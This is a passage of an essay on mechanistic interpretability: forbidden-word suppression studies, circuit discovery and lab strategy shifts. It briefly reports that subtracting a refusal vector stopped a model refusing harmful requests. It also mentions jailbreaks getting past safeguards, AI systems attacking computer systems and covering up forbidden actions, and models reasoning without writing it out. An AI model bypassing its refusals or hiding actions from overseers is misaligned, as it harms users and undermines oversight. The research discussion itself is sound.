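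Later studies of forbidden words show no steady trend with size either. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models for "ironic rebound", in which an instruction not to mention a word makes the word more likely. The rebound was brief in the smallest, stronger and longer in mid-sized models, and slight or absent in GPT-OSS-20B.

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani et al., 2026) tested two models on Taboo in Italian, a game where a player describes a word without using any of the related words on a list. gpt-oss-20b followed the rules on 97.4% of 194 cards with step-by-step reasoning switched on, and on 72.2% without it. Gemma-3-4b, which has about a fifth as many parameters, followed them on 91.2%, so reasoning may matter more here than size. Reasoning also changes what an explanation has to cover. A model that reasons first can check its words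 against the list over many tokens, whereas Llama-2 had to begin its one-word answer at once.

These results show how often models obey, but not whether the more obedient models have simpler mechanisms. Finding that out would require examining their heads and MLPs one by one.

### When and where does a ban fail?

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Shailesh Rana studied nearly the same task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a newer model about the same size as Llama-2-7b-chat. Rana assembled 2,500 prompts that each call for one particular word, such as "The capital of France is", and ran them with and without an instruction not to use that word. With the ban in place, Rana sampled 16 answers per prompt, or 40,000 in total.

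The model broke the ban in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the ban, P₀, was below 0.2, and in 44% when P₀ was at least 0.8. Rana fitted a logistic curve to the trend:

probability of a violation = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The curve rises from 5% at P₀ = 0 to 45% at P₀ = 1. Individual prompts vary widely around it, so it predicts the failure rate for a group of prompts much better than the outcome for any one prompt. The filters on the Llama-2 prompts removed cases of weak suppression, so Rana's data cover the failures that the earlier analysis left out.

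To find where the model's computation differs between obeying and failing, Rana estimated the forbidden word's probability after each of the 28 layers. The two groups diverged only in the last six. In the final layer, attention pushed the word's logit down and the MLP pushed it up. For words with P₀ of at least 0.8, the average contributions under the ban were:

| Outcome | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
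| Model avoided the word | −1.2 | +9.7 |
| Model said the word | −0.8 | +12.4 |

The MLP's contribution differs by about 2.8 logits between the outcomes, while attention's differs by only 0.4. An explanation limited to attention heads, like the one the Llama-2 team attempted, would miss most of the difference in this layer. But the MLP may be responding to information from the heads, and Rana did not trace the effect to individual heads or neurons.

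Rana also tested whether the model fails because it attends more to the forbidden word than to "Do not". This cannot explain the failures, because the model did so in 92.6% of successes and 89.6% of failures. An earlier version of the paper had classified failures without checking how often the same signs appeared in successes. A more useful sign of failure was that the ban raised the word's probability, which happened in 27% of failures and 13% of successes.

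Attention was a poor guide to a head's role in Llama-2 too. *Forbidden Facts* includes head L31H27 in the suppression circuit it identifies but not L19H13, even though L19H13 attends more to the forbidden word and has a more suppressive OV circuit.

Mann and colleagues did disable individual heads one at a time, and found that 15 to 20, out of more than 1,000, accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. This looks like the short list of components in Llama-2, but these heads raise the forbidden word's probability, so the result concerns the failure to suppress a word. The baseline is also unusual because it is the word's probability after a long stretch of distracting text. Some of the rebound may occur just because the prompt mentioned the word recently.

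The strongest amplifying heads were in layers 12 to 17, well before the layers where Rana found the divergence. Both results can be right, because disabling a head also changes what later layers do, whereas Rana's figures, like first-order patching, include only a component's direct contribution to the output. A head in the middle of the network could therefore matter mainly through its influence on a late MLP.

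Llama models seem to keep representing a forbidden concept even when they avoid the word. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to detect concepts in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The classifiers detected a concept more readily when the prompt forbade it than when the prompt left it out, even when the model avoided the word and even when the instruction described the concept without naming it. This fits a mechanism that lowers a word's score near the output and leaves the concept in place. It does not show how the mechanism works, since a classifier can detect information that the model never uses.

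### Are heads and MLPs the wrong units?

The team compared choosing units, or a "basis", to decompiling a Haskell program into C++. Haskell programs are built largely from functions applied to other functions, while C++ programs usually list steps that update variables. A C++ version could behave identically and still be baffling to read. Neural networks may have a similar problem because of superposition, which means they can represent more features than they have dimensions by spreading each feature over many units. Each unit then takes part in many features.

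Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo this. They express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set, where each feature ideally stands for one concept. Candussio and colleagues tried them on Taboo. For each forbidden word, they found the feature that responded to it most strongly in Gemma-3-4b. While the model wrote its description, they pushed the residual stream away from the average of those features. This produced valid descriptions on 55.7% of cards, compared with 34.0% without intervention and 91.2% when the prompt listed the forbidden words.

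That is a poor result for the features as a means of control, but it is little evidence of how Gemma obeys a ban, because the steered model was never given one. The experiment also used only one feature per word. Steering's one advantage was that its descriptions were easier to guess. When Gemma did the guessing, it ranked the target among its ten most likely words for 21.1% of the steered descriptions, compared with 11.3% of the prompted ones.

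Finer units worked better for arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues reproduced most of Llama3-8B's performance with about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, and matched 91% of the most important neurons to recognisable heuristics. A messy mechanism can thus be described fairly completely in plain terms. Arithmetic makes this unusually easy, though, because researchers can plot a neuron's activity on a grid of every possible pair of numbers, and no such grid exists for all the words a prompt might forbid.

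Smaller units also bring a new difficulty. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and checked them for two properties. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across examples of a task. It is specific if disabling it harms that task more than disabling the circuits of other tasks does. With one standard method of finding circuits, they obtained these results:

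| Units | Typical share of an example's circuit that recurs in at least half of all examples | Extra accuracy lost when disabling the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent but hardly specific, while circuits of neurons were specific but hardly consistent. Li and Subramani also tested sparse-autoencoder features in one model, and these behaved much like neurons. Changing the units therefore doesn't automatically give a simple account of a task, at least with the units available so far.

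"Forbidden Facts" did not test whether its 35 components also matter for tasks without a banned word. If many of them do, as the copy-suppression explanation would suggest, some of the apparent mess comes from components that mainly serve other purposes.

The list may also merge several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed arithmetic problems with prompts about which object is in which box. The usual procedure returned a single circuit that worked about as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone, even though the arithmetic circuit failed completely on the box prompts. Even one task can involve different mechanisms. The researchers compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, and each variant's circuit worked for the other in only 43 pairs.

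The ranking of Llama-2's components averages over prompts about places, languages, sports and other topics. Some heads favour particular categories of word, so the heads that suppress "California" may not be the ones that suppress "French". Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by the components that matter for each one before looking for circuits. Doing this with the forbidden-fact prompts might yield several short explanations instead of one long one.

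Arditi's study of refusal, also from December 2023, shows how much a different unit of analysis can help. For each of the six main refusal heads, Arditi and a collaborator calculated the average difference in output between harmful and harmless requests of the form "Tell me how to make a ...". The six differences pointed in similar directions, so they averaged them into one vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream made the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it could stop it from refusing harmful ones. They concluded that a mechanistic understanding of refusal looked tractable.

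They reached this result without explaining why any of the six heads responds to harmful requests. Refusal is also an easier target, because a model can refuse every dangerous request in much the same words, so one direction can work for all of them. Suppressing "California" requires a different change to the output than suppressing "French" does. The refusal experiments covered only one prompt format and one kind of harm.

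### Should understanding be the goal?

The second lesson Wang and colleagues drew, which would apply even if they had found a simple explanation, was that their standard for good interpretability research was at fault. They had started out believing that such research fully reverse-engineers a model and explains it in terms people can understand. They had failed by that standard, but they found it hard to say exactly how.

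"Forbidden Facts" illustrates the problem with an imaginary researcher at a company called "OpenMind", who claims to have a full mechanistic explanation of the company's language model. A sceptic asks why a certain jailbreak works. The researcher replies that the model splits the text into tokens, turns the tokens into vectors and passes these through each layer in turn until the bad response comes out. The researcher can trace every number, but the sceptic still hasn't learned why the jailbreak works.

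The team concluded that "understanding" is too subjective to be the final goal, because an explanation that satisfies one person may not satisfy another. Researchers who pursue it for its own sake may choose methods that look good to humans over useful ones, study whatever is easiest to see, and report their best examples. Such methods might fail on the larger models that matter most. In response to OpenMind, the team said that mechanistic explanations are valuable insofar as they help people develop and deploy AI safely.

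The story doesn't quite show that understanding is subjective. OpenMind's explanation doesn't help anyone predict, without running them, which other prompts will get past the model's safeguards. Researchers can measure whether an explanation does that, and the result has little to do with taste. The story better supports its warning about attractive explanations. Rana's attention pattern is a good example of one that failed when someone checked the successes.

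The team recommended that researchers set a concrete goal before starting a project and update it as they go. They thought this would also make breakthroughs more likely to improve safety than to make models more capable. If the goal is only to keep certain words out of a model's answers, researchers don't need to understand the model. Candussio and colleagues blocked the forbidden words and related words while Gemma was generating text, and it followed the rules on 98.5% of cards. This works because the list of words is known in advance. No such list exists for deception or dangerous advice, where interpretability has more to offer.

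Wang and colleagues admitted that they had no precise test for which projects are worth doing, and that nobody can easily predict what more basic research will produce. They left it to individual researchers to balance what is interesting against what is important.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, reached a similar judgement about one of his own team's projects. "Fact Finding", also from late 2023, examined how early MLP layers in the model Pythia 2.8B look up which of three sports an athlete plays. Using 1,500 athletes, the team found that the lookup was spread over several layers, with no clear structure inside them. They recommended treating those layers as a black box and studying the representations they produce. Nanda later called the results "fairly negative" but considered the project useful because it helped move him away from ambitious reverse-engineering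 and improved his later research.

### What do laboratories aim for now?

By late 2025 his team had made this change of direction its official strategy. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that they had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to working directly on problems that affect whether advanced AI goes well. They judge progress by proxy tasks, which have measurable results and stand in for a real safety goal.

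*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows research driven by curiosity, but recommends that exploratory projects start in a realistic setting, have a time limit, and end with a proxy task as a check. It also recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing complex ones only when those fail. These rules provide much of the practical test that Wang and colleagues lacked.

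In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supported the change by citing Anthropic's research on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods. The interviewer Robert Wiblin summarised Nanda's position: the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it has turned to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude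 Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that investigators need to know what led AI systems to attack real computer systems and try to cover up forbidden actions.

Those investigations still require understanding. To find out why a model hid an action, an investigator must explain that one decision, which may be possible without explaining every component. This is close to what "Forbidden Facts" means by using understanding as a tool.

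Others still defend the original aim. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that reports of its death are "greatly exaggerated", and points to increasingly simple and faithful circuits, including recent results on circuit sparsity. Researchers in this area train models with few internal connections so that their circuits are easier to isolate. Their work could show that a capable model can be simple inside, but it would not by itself explain a model trained in the ordinary way, like Llama-2. The essay also argues that mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability research, rejects the idea that AI must remain a black box.

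A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defended basic research more generally, arguing that scientists can almost never say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what mechanics and evolution would change, especially before they had the theories. These are famous successes chosen in hindsight, so they don't show how often open-ended research produces useful results. They are a reason not to demand a forecast of the benefits before a project begins, but the DeepMind team recommends time limits and final checks, which are less strict.
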